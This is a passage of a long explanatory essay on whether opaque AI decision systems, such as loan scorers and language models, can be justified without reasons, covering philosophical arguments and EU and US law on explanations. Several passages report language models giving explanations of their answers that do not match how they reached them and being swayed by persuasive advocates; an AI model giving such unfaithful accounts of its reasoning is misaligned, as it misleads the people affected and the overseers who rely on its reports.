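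Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed high-stakes model, and that the extra work can improve accuracy. Her example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using data that included dispatchers' typed notes and nineteenth-century accounting records. On a fixed version of the data, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the power company's engineers could understand the simple models, they spotted errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is a good example of readability increasing accuracy, but Rudin advocates readable models and the project was her own, and a lender with clean data would have less to gain.

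Language models could reduce the labour by writing the code for a readable model, but an expert would still have to check it. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction programs for data with the same problem as the pneumonia records. Without guidance, none of the first six models they tested corrected for it in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of their child-welfare programs and 2% of their healthcare programs. Sometimes a model's explanation mentioned the problem but its code did not correct for it. When the prompt specified what to estimate, which assumption to make and which procedure to use, 99% to 100% of the programs were right, but only someone who already understands the problem can write that prompt.

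Readable models are also less profitable. A company that charges courts for each use of a score would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public, which might suit charities and universities better than software companies.

Finally, people may game a published rule. Suppose applicants learn that the lender's tree checks for debts above 40% of income. Someone at 41% could borrow from her brother to pay her debts down to 39% before applying, then borrow again afterwards to repay him. If enough people did this, applicants just below the limit would default more often, and the tree would become less accurate than it was in tests on past loans. Those tests can't measure this drop in accuracy, because nobody knew the rule when the loans were made.

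Secrecy offers only partial protection, since outsiders may be able to reconstruct a simple rule from its decisions. Rudin notes that this gives companies a reason to make their models complicated. A lender that publishes its rule could instead choose features that are harder to manipulate, such as average debts over the past year, which a week's loan from a brother would barely change.

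## Which decisions need reasons, and whether accuracy can replace them

Suppose the lender has tested both kinds of model. The opaque scorer classifies 76 of every 100 applicants correctly, and the best readable tree classifies 74 correctly. The lender could write to the refused applicant, "We can't tell you why our software refused you, but it makes fewer mistakes than any rule we could show you." Whether this answer is good enough depends on what she would have used a reason for.

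### What an applicant can do with a reason

She might use it to find an error of fact, such as a loan the lender counted although she had already repaid it. A lender with an opaque model could help by sending her a copy of all the data it entered. That would be enough if there were ten facts, but with 500 she would also need to know which ones mattered, and that takes a faithful explanation. An accuracy test is no substitute, because if one file in 100 contains a mistake like hers, correcting all of them would raise the scorer's accuracy by at most one percentage point. The lender could therefore report excellent results and never find her error.

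If she also wants to challenge the decision, she needs a claim she can dispute and a standard to judge it by, such as "with a late payment on record, our limit is 40%". *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) compares several accounts of why people should be able to contest AI systems that assist courts. On one account, contesting a decision is valuable because it corrects errors. On others, it is valuable even if the result stays the same, because a court respects people's dignity by letting them respond to what counts against them.

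Accuracy could replace challenges only on the first account. Suppose appeals raise the share of correct decisions from 90% to 92%, while a better model with no appeals reaches 95%. Someone who cares only about the number of errors should choose the better model. But the remaining 5% of people would have no way to show that the decisions about them were wrong.

A reason can also help to show that the lender treats like cases alike, but explaining one decision is not enough. Suppose the model in effect limits the debts of people with a late payment to 40% of income in one district and 50% in another. Every refusal letter cites high debts and looks reasonable. Somebody has to compare many decisions, or read a rule that covers everyone, to notice the difference.

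Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the difference either. If the model makes 200 mistakes about 2,000 applicants, it is 90% accurate whether the mistakes fall evenly on both districts or all fall on one. The lender can measure accuracy separately for each district without explanations, but it will check only the groups that somebody thought to compare. A language model that samples its answers may even treat two identical files differently.

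### Planning a life around a decision

The applicant may also want to know what to change. She can learn this from a counterfactual explanation after a refusal, but Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that people often need this information much earlier. He imagines a system called GOV-1 that chooses candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. No team of people or other algorithm would choose better. Applicants can ask a different system to reconsider, the government answers for mistakes, and people trust the results, but nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers.

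A student who hopes to work for the government therefore can't tell whether to aim for higher grades or spend a year abroad. She may have given up a role in the student union to take an extra mathematics course, and she doesn't know whether this helped. Vaassen concludes that opaque decisions in life-changing matters make it harder for people to shape their lives around their own goals. He adds that such decisions make people less responsible for the outcome, since someone who can't know what counts can hardly be blamed for not preparing.

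In Vaassen's example, GOV-1 is already as accurate as anyone could ask for, so more accuracy would not help the student. The example is therefore a good argument against treating accuracy as a complete substitute for reasons.

However, the argument doesn't require a fully readable model. For Vaassen, a system is transparent to people to the extent that they can grasp what causes its outcomes. They don't need to know the mechanism, just as they don't need to know how a volume control works to use it. An accurate list of the nodes that were active in a network would be useless to them. They need patterns that hold in most circumstances, such as "without a degree, you have almost no chance", and several realistic changes to choose from, because moving house may be easy for one person and impossible for another.

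Vaassen thinks methods that vary a model's inputs might supply such patterns, but he leaves open whether those methods are reliable. In our example, the lender could announce in advance that it usually refuses people with a late payment and debts above 40% of income. This announcement would be exact if the lender used the small tree, but only approximate if it used the opaque scorer, and it might stop being true when the lender retrained the scorer.

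### The case for judging by results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. They still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Vaassen recounts how the philosopher Alex John London questioned demands for transparent AI by pointing out that doctors and researchers often don't fully understand common treatments. If trials show that a treatment works, doctors are right to use it. On this accuracy-first view, people should judge an opaque model the same way.

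The history of medicine also shows the danger of relying on explanations. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. This theory was easy to understand, but trials eventually showed that less extensive operations worked as well for many patients, so the larger operation had done needless harm.

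Choosing a readable model can harm people too. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a readable one finds 85, a hospital that uses the readable model will miss five more tumours in every 100, in patients who would probably have preferred a diagnosis to an explanation of the model's decision.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is often a poor way to get what people want from it. An auditor looking for discrimination can compare a model's decisions across groups, and a hospital that wants a reliable model can test it on new patients. The experiments with New York flats support her view, because people who saw a model's weights were no better than others at deciding when to follow it.

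Supporters of the accuracy-first view can defend it even in the case of the pneumonia model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. The model could have been right about the risk under normal hospital care, and someone who understood how the data arose could have prevented its misuse without being able to read the model. That is a fair point, but in practice the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule.

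### Where the comparison with medicine works

The comparison works well for a tumour scan. A biopsy or later scans will usually show whether the software was right. The patient and her doctor have the same goal, and she can refuse the scan or ask for a second opinion. Her doctor can also give her a reason of a kind, which is that the software found more tumours than specialists did in a trial. This is a good reason to use it, since the scan is meant to find tumours.

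The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than many accuracy tests meet. In a randomised drug trial, researchers give the treatment to some patients but not others and compare what happens to them. A hospital that follows this example would try the software in actual use and measure whether patients do better, rather than rely on tests on past records.

The comparison is weaker for a loan, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender's goals also differ from the applicant's. It could make a good profit while refusing many people who would have repaid, and the applicant gains nothing from that profit. She agreed to an assessment when she applied, but if every lender uses a similar score, she can't realistically avoid being scored this way.

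The comparison fails for entitlements. A person who meets the legal conditions for a disability benefit has a right to it. Suppose a woman meets them, but 95% of claimants with records like hers don't. A model that refused all of these claimants would be right 95% of the time, but it would still deny her the benefit she is entitled to. She needs somebody to consider whether she meets the conditions.

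Accuracy is also a poor guide to punishment, because no later event can show whether a robber should have got four years in prison or six. Researchers can measure rearrests, but preventing further crime is only one purpose of a sentence. A court that relied on predicted rearrest alone would punish people for what others with similar records had done.

In other cases, people disagree about the standard itself. GOV-1 can choose the best candidates only if everyone accepts one account of what makes a good official, but some people might value efficiency most and others kindness to the public. If the developers trained GOV-1 on past promotions, they adopted the standards of whoever made those promotions. An accuracy test would then measure how well GOV-1 applied those standards, but the student might reasonably object to the standards themselves.

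### Are we asking more of machines than of people?

A loan officer can't report what happened in her brain when she refused an application, and her stated reasons may be wrong. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence of such problems in human decisions and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. We usually justify our actions by citing beliefs and aims, which Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form instead of describing the system's inner workings.

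Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarises the double standard argument before criticising it. According to this argument, people often make a decision through a process they can't observe and rationalise it afterwards, yet we still consider them transparent enough to make decisions. If an opaque AI system is at least as transparent as people are, it seems inconsistent to demand more transparency from it.

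*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, applies a similar argument to generative AI. The firm argues that a loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy affected her decision to refuse a mortgage, and that an applicant needs to know only the main factors. It concedes that a language model's own account of its answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". But when it compares AI with human reviewers, it supposes that a tool for scoring job applications can name the two factors that mattered most. If that tool is a language model, the firm is assuming that most of the problem of getting an accurate explanation has already been solved.

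Hill responds to the double-standard argument by saying that human opacity is at least familiar. People's hidden processes are fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, whereas AI systems differ in their data and goals and change quickly, so they might discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. This is plausible, although Hill offers no measurements. But a model is easier to check than a person in one respect, because a lender can run the same file through it 1,000 times with different postcodes, whereas a loan officer would soon recognise the file.

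A more important difference is that a person can be held to a reason after giving it. Suppose a loan officer says, "With a late payment on record, our limit is 40%," and this is a rationalisation. Her manager can still question her about it, discipline her if it is false, and expect her to apply the same limit to the next applicant. The reason therefore restricts her later decisions even if it did not cause the first one.

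A language model can answer questions about its decision, but its answers may have little to do with how it reached that decision, and it may change the decision under pressure. Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin had AI models argue opposite sides of real appeal cases before another model acting as judge. According to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average across 20 configurations, and more than 90% in the most extreme pairings. If the advocates' ability had made no difference, each would have won about half.

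Some of this effect is desirable, because a judge ought to respond to better arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) starts from the premise that a decision-maker should be open to persuasion but also able to "make and stand over their own decision". It reports strong evidence that legal content influenced the models, but its results can't show how much of the effect came from content rather than rhetoric. It also notes that the models should be compared with human experts. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that the models are easier to sway than judges, but we have good reason to worry that a model would favour applicants who can afford a skilled advocate.

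Holding a language model responsible serves no purpose, because it can't pay compensation or lose a job. A lender that uses one can pay compensation, and its staff can answer for refusing a loan. But if they have only the model's output, they must defend the decision without knowing the reasons for it.

A model's reasons don't bind it either. It may cite a 40% limit to one applicant and then not apply it in the next conversation, where it has no record of the first. The lender could store the reasons, add them to later prompts and overturn any decision that conflicts with them. This would work, but only because the lender had turned the reasons into a written rule. Anyone could then check a refusal against that rule, and the model would only propose decisions.

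Human institutions also often fall short of these conditions. Many refused applicants never get to question anybody, and some managers don't care whether their staff are consistent. The reply to Zerilli and colleagues therefore supports institutions that check people's reasons and hold them to account, but not a loan officer who refuses people on a hunch and never has to defend it.

### How explanations affect appeals

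In 2026, researchers at two Dublin universities reported what explanations do to people's willingness to object. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with help from AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the average scores on scales with a maximum of seven:

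| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Courts could reasonably welcome these results if their decisions are sound and their explanations are true, because pointless appeals waste everyone's time and money.

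But participants who read about an imaginary case couldn't check whether its explanation was faithful. A false explanation that read equally well would probably have reassured them just as much. A description of how the AI worked also reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the particular recommendation, even though people can't learn from a general description whether the court was right in their own case.

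Unfaithful explanations are dangerous because they can discourage appeals, which are one of the main ways to discover mistakes. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 100 people because of their postcodes. Without explanations, 60 of them might appeal. If all 100 receive convincing letters that give their debts as the reason, perhaps only 45 appeal, and they argue about debts instead of postcodes. The lender might see the fall in appeals as a sign that its decisions had improved.

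These figures are invented, and the Dublin researchers measured intentions, which may differ from what people do after losing a real case. Still, their results are a good reason not to judge explanations by how much people trust them. A lender that judged its letters this way could end up choosing the ones that best discouraged people from finding its mistakes.

### A test for opaque systems

We can combine these arguments into a test. Opacity rules out a system for making a decision if all of the following are true:

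- Somebody has a claim to a justification of the decision.
- Outcomes alone can't show whether the decision was correct.
- Nothing independent of the model supplies the reason.

All three parts of the test matter. If nobody is entitled to a justification, nobody is wronged by not getting one. If outcomes can show whether decisions are correct, good results in a trial can justify relying on the system. And if a written rule or a person's own judgement supports the decision, the people affected can examine that support without understanding the model. A system that passes the test may still be unacceptable because it is inaccurate or discriminates.

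| Decision | Claim to a justification? | Can outcomes show it was correct? | Independent reason? | Does opacity rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Rarely | Yes, users can check the spam folder | Usually none | No |
| Tumour scan | Yes | Mostly, through biopsies and later scans | Sometimes, from a doctor's own reading | No, if trials support it |
| Loan | Yes | Only partly | Only if a rule or a person supplies one | Yes, if the score is the only ground |
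| Prison sentence | Yes | No | Only if the judge supplies one | Yes, if the system sets any part of the sentence |

Whether a piece of software's decisions need reasons can depend on what people use it for. If a large email provider's filter blocks a small company's invoices to thousands of customers, the company has a much better claim to a reason than someone whose newsletter ends up in one spam folder. A hospital might use a tumour model to decide who gets a scarce operation. Later scans could show whether the model had predicted survival correctly, but not whether the hospital should prioritise the patients with the best chances or those in the greatest need.

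The loan is the hardest of the four cases. A refusal may determine whether the applicant can buy a home, and the law in many places gives her a right to reasons. Some people regard lending as ordinary business, though, and might say that a lender owes her no more than a shop owes a customer it turns away. Repayment records can show that the scorer works well on average, but not whether it was right about her or whether her postcode is a fair ground for refusal. The lender shouldn't refuse her on the score alone, but if its written rule independently supports the refusal, it can give her that reason even though the scorer is opaque.

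An opaque system can at most inform a judge's decision about a prison sentence. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention OxRec, which Sweden uses to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Researchers can test such predictions against what happens later, but a correct prediction doesn't determine how much punishment somebody deserves. The judge has to give reasons for the whole sentence, yet people often follow a machine's advice even when they are supposed to decide for themselves. If a judge's own reasons support four years and an opaque risk score persuades her to impose five, the prisoner can read and appeal against her reasons for the first four years, but he has only the score for the fifth.

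## What the law requires when a decision is automated

Legislators and courts have set their own rules for which decisions need reasons. In the European Union, the right to an explanation depends largely on whether a person took part in the decision. American credit law requires reasons for a refusal whether a person or software made it. Neither system bans opaque models outright, but a lender that uses one may be unable to give the explanation the law requires.

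### How two articles of the GDPR work together

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

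A lender can still automate such decisions in three situations:

- The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the applicant's interests.
- The applicant has explicitly consented.

If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let her give her side, contest the refusal and ask for a person to intervene. It must meet further conditions to base the decision on sensitive data, such as her health or ethnic origin.

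Article 15(1)(h) gives her the information she needs to use these rights. If she asks, the lender must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision and tell her what the processing means for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to provide the same kind of information even if she doesn't ask.

The type of model doesn't affect whether Article 22 applies. If the lender's small tree refuses online applications without anyone reviewing them, the article applies as it would to a language model. It doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. For the Dutch data protection authority, that person's role must be more than symbolic, according to NL Digital Government (2025).

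### When a credit score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from other companies, so it isn't always obvious who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information.

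The CJEU (2023) rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

The main argument against a narrower reading was that it could have left OQ unable to get an explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA would know how it had calculated the score but have no duty to explain it, while the bank might have the duty but not the information.

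The judgment allowed SCHUFA to continue credit scoring if one of the three exceptions applied. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether a national law on scoring met the requirements for an exception. The German court had serious doubts, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

If our lender bought its risk scores from an agency and refused nearly everyone above 0.60, the agency would be making automated decisions and would have to explain them. If the lender regularly approved people with worse scores because of other facts, the agency would have a better defence. The CJEU gave no percentage for "strongly", so a lender that follows the score in 60 of 100 cases can't be sure whether the agency's scores count as automated decisions.

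The same reasoning could apply to a language model that recommends a refusal to a loan officer who almost always agrees. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and part of the argument depended on the duty to explain and the information needed to do so being split between them. When the lender runs the model itself, it has both, so it is less certain that a court would treat the recommendation as the decision.

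### Why neither a formula nor every step is enough

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.

The company went to court and argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to say more. It had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. Yet the operator had received an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the city of Vienna refused, even though the company had told her nothing new.

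A second Austrian court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

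The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Lawyers had disputed this because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. The company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it.

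This is close to Miller's point that a complete trace is a poor explanation. The CJEU objected to accounts that are too long or technical to be useful, so the ruling still allows a full account of the small tree, whose two tests are short enough for anyone to follow.

Under the judgment, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. A lender can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation even for an opaque scorer. But the complexity of a model doesn't relieve a company of its duty to explain.

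The explanation must describe what was "actually applied", as well as being clear. A letter that cites debts when the postcode made the difference would fail this test, but an applicant couldn't tell this from the letter. The Austrian court had asked whether she must be able to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list, but pointed out that she has a separate right to see the personal data and check that they are correct. Data protection authorities can also demand the information they need to investigate, but an authority that receives an opaque model still has to find out what the model did.

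### A regulator's scale from small trees to opaque models

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on these rights in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises its main requirements. The authority asked for comments by 26 May and planned to publish its guidance later in the year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a conference workshop on the draft. The draft is one regulator's reading of the GDPR, and a court could disagree with it.

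Its most useful contribution for choosing a model is a scale of explainability, which PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes in detail:

| Group | Examples | Authority's view |
|---|---|---|
| Insightful | A few rules, a small regression, a small decision tree | Relatively easy to explain |
| To be made transparent | Many rules, a regression with many variables, a large decision tree, some neural networks | Needs extra techniques, such as SHAP, LIME or counterfactual explanations |
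| Opaque | Non-linear systems, often with many inputs, whose logic current techniques can't recover | No technique yet appears to explain them sufficiently for automated decisions |

The authority illustrates the first group with a model of house prices in Groningen, in which a home costs €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. A flat of 80 square metres would cost €500,000. The authority associates readable models with three properties: the output changes in proportion to the input, increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction, and few factors interact.

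The small tree lacks the first property, proportionality. An increase in debts from 30% to 39% of income doesn't change the decision, but for someone with a late payment, an increase from 40% to 41% turns an approval into a refusal. People can still follow the tree easily, so the authority is right to put small trees in the first group, but a model doesn't have to be proportional to be readable.

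For the second group, the authority cites research that found no available technique complete enough to let people check a decision about them. An organisation may therefore have to add its own information to the output of SHAP or LIME, whose limits are partly mathematical. Before using an opaque model, the organisation has to work out whether it will be able to give the required explanation.

The authority also rejects a language model's own explanation of how it reached an answer. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer but hasn't described how it produced that answer. The authority reasons that a language model can't assess its own parameters or training. The hint tests support the authority's conclusion more firmly than this reasoning does. A lender can't treat a model's stated reasons as the logic "actually applied" without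 testing them.

The draft seems stricter than the CJEU's judgment about what an explanation must include. The CJEU thought that a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes would have led to a different result, might be enough in CK's case. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch authority wants a personal explanation to cover the data used, the weights of the factors, intermediate steps such as scores, and the connection between the data and the outcome. A lender using an opaque scorer could supply a counterfactual explanation and still be unable to supply the rest. The CJEU's remark concerned a credit assessment based on a limited set of personal data, so it doesn't settle whether a counterfactual explanation is enough when a language model has processed a 40-page file.

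The draft also shows how an explanation can expose an unlawful decision. In its example, as recounted by PPC Land, an automated system refused a Finnish man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. This revealed the problem without describing the system's inner workings.

People can use rights like his only if they know about them. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, which the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

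### The AI Act and the dispute over Article 22

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the act, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

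Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer made the final decision using an AI system's score, the applicant could still ask what part the score played. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification. An applicant would probably find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though a lawyer could argue that it already applies.

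From 20 November 2026, a new consumer credit directive will let people ask a lender for human intervention if their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The right is broader than Article 22 because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, so the right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The directive mainly covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and does not cover mortgages.

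In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Data protection authorities have usually interpreted "necessary" more strictly, so the change would make it easier for the lender to automate refusals. The applicant would keep the right to contest a decision. The Dutch government warned that parts of the wider package would undermine basic principles of data protection, and in April 2026 PPC Land still described the negotiations as contested.

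### The reasons an American lender must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can either include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

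The lender must give its principal reasons, and they must accurately describe factors it considered. Neither "You didn't meet our internal standards" nor "your credit score was too low" is enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender also needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason.

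An American applicant may therefore learn less than a European one about how to get a different decision. But she has a right to reasons even if no computer was involved. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must come from the facts the officer actually reviewed.

If a lender uses a scoring system, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Another is to compare it with the average for all applicants. The choice can change which reason comes first. Suppose the lender uses its points system, which refuses anyone with five or more points. These averages are invented:

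| | High debts | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 3 | 2 |
| Average for people who only just passed | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| *Difference* | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Average for all applicants | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| *Difference* | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Her late payment is the main reason if the lender compares her with people who only just passed, but her debts are the main reason if it compares her with all applicants. The lender can list both factors when there are only two, but when a system uses 50, the method of comparison can determine which four it tells her about.

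The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, applied these rules to complex algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. In the first, it said that a lender can't use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item from its sample list if that item doesn't describe the real reason. The circulars set out how the bureau reads the law, and it can withdraw them. The duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it comes from the act and Regulation B.

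Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lenders that rely on a credit score from an outside agency must also give the applicant the score and its key factors, usually no more than four. American law so addresses part of the SCHUFA problem by making the lender pass on information from the agency.

California's privacy regulator has gone further, adopting rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. From 1 January 2027, businesses using this technology must tell people in advance, usually let them opt out, and explain on request the technology's logic and how they used its output. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal law on financial privacy. This exemption would probably cover most of the applicant's loan file, so she would still depend mainly on the federal credit rules.

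### Two American cases about secret scores

Public bodies in the United States must also respect the constitutional right to due process, which generally includes a fair chance to respond before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Two courts reached different results when people challenged secret scores on this ground.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after reading a report that included his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

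The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate his COMPAS scores, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also ruled that judges can't use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing them must carry warnings, including one that the scoring method is secret.

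In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. HISD* (2017), a school district had used secret software to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers for low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score, so they could not find errors in the data or the code.

A federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The judge added that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to stop using it for dismissals. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

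The cases differ mainly in the role the scores played. The Wisconsin court was satisfied that the sentence had support independent of the score, while in Houston a score could itself be grounds for firing a teacher. But the Wisconsin court's answer is weak on one point, because confirming that the input data are correct doesn't show whether the software weighed them sensibly. The cases also differ in authority. *Loomis* was a final decision by a state's highest court, while the Houston ruling only allowed a claim to continue. Neither helps our applicant against a private lender, because due process restricts only the government.

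### The same refusal by a tree and by a language model

Suppose a lender in the EU uses the small tree to refuse the applicant, with no human involved. The lender could write, "We refuse applications if debts are above 40% of income and there is a late payment. Your debts are 45% of your income and you have one late payment. We would have approved the loan if your debts had been 40% or less of your income, or if you had no late payment." The letter gives the data used, the procedure actually applied and the changes that would have reversed the decision. It should satisfy both the CJEU and the Dutch authority.

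The lender would still have to show that an exception to Article 22 applied and offer to have a person who could reconsider her case review it. In the United States, it could give "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past credit obligations" as its reasons. Both phrases appear on Regulation B's sample form, and both would be accurate here.

If a language model refuses the same applicant after reading her whole file, the lender can send the same letter, but it can no longer check that the letter is accurate by following two tests.

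The lender's best option is probably to experiment. It could run the file 100 times and then change one fact at a time:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 88 |
| No late payment | 31 |
| Debts of 35% of income | 24 |
| Different postcode | 87 |

These invented results would be good evidence that her debts and late payment were principal reasons and that her postcode wasn't. The lender could use them for an American notice and for the kind of counterfactual explanation the CJEU described. But Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason, and an untested detail in her file, such as her first name or a branch clerk's remark, might have had as large an effect. Under the Dutch draft, a language model would probably count as opaque, and these experiments wouldn't be enough.

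In the EU, a language model creates two further problems that the tree avoids. The first is sensitive data. If the file mentions that the applicant paid late because she was in hospital, the model may use information about her health, which generally requires her explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest. The tree uses only her debts and whether she has a late payment. The second is consistency. Under the GDPR's preamble, a lender should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and take measures to minimise errors. It would struggle to defend a procedure that refuses her in 88 of 100 runs on the same file and approves her in the other 12.

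### What the law forbids, makes difficult and leaves open

Some conduct is clearly unlawful. In the EU, a lender can't automate refusals outside the three exceptions, and it can't answer a request for an explanation with only a formula. In the United States, it can't give a reason that played no part in the decision. Laws against discrimination also apply, so an accurate explanation doesn't excuse a lender that refuses people because of their ethnicity.

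EU law also prevents companies from using trade secrets as a complete defence. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information if this would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the applicant can see. The Dutch draft has a similar rule for companies that fear applicants will game the system. According to PPC Land, a company may shorten an explanation if it can demonstrate a concrete risk, but it must still explain as much as possible and tell the person why it has left something out. American credit notices conflict less with secrecy, because a lender can name its principal reasons without revealing their weights.

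Using a language model to make the decision isn't forbidden in itself, but it makes these duties hard to meet. The lender has to know its reasons well enough to state them accurately, and it has a month to respond to an EU request, which it can extend by two months in complex cases. It can easily meet that deadline with a decision tree, but with a language model it may have to run new experiments for every applicant who asks. To run them, it must keep the version that made the decision available.

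The law leaves open how accurate an explanation has to be. The CJEU requires an account of what the company actually did, and Regulation B requires the actual reasons, but neither sets an acceptable error rate for explanation methods. A court might accept a method that names the right factors in 95% of cases, or it might decide that the applicant is entitled to an explanation that is right in her own case.

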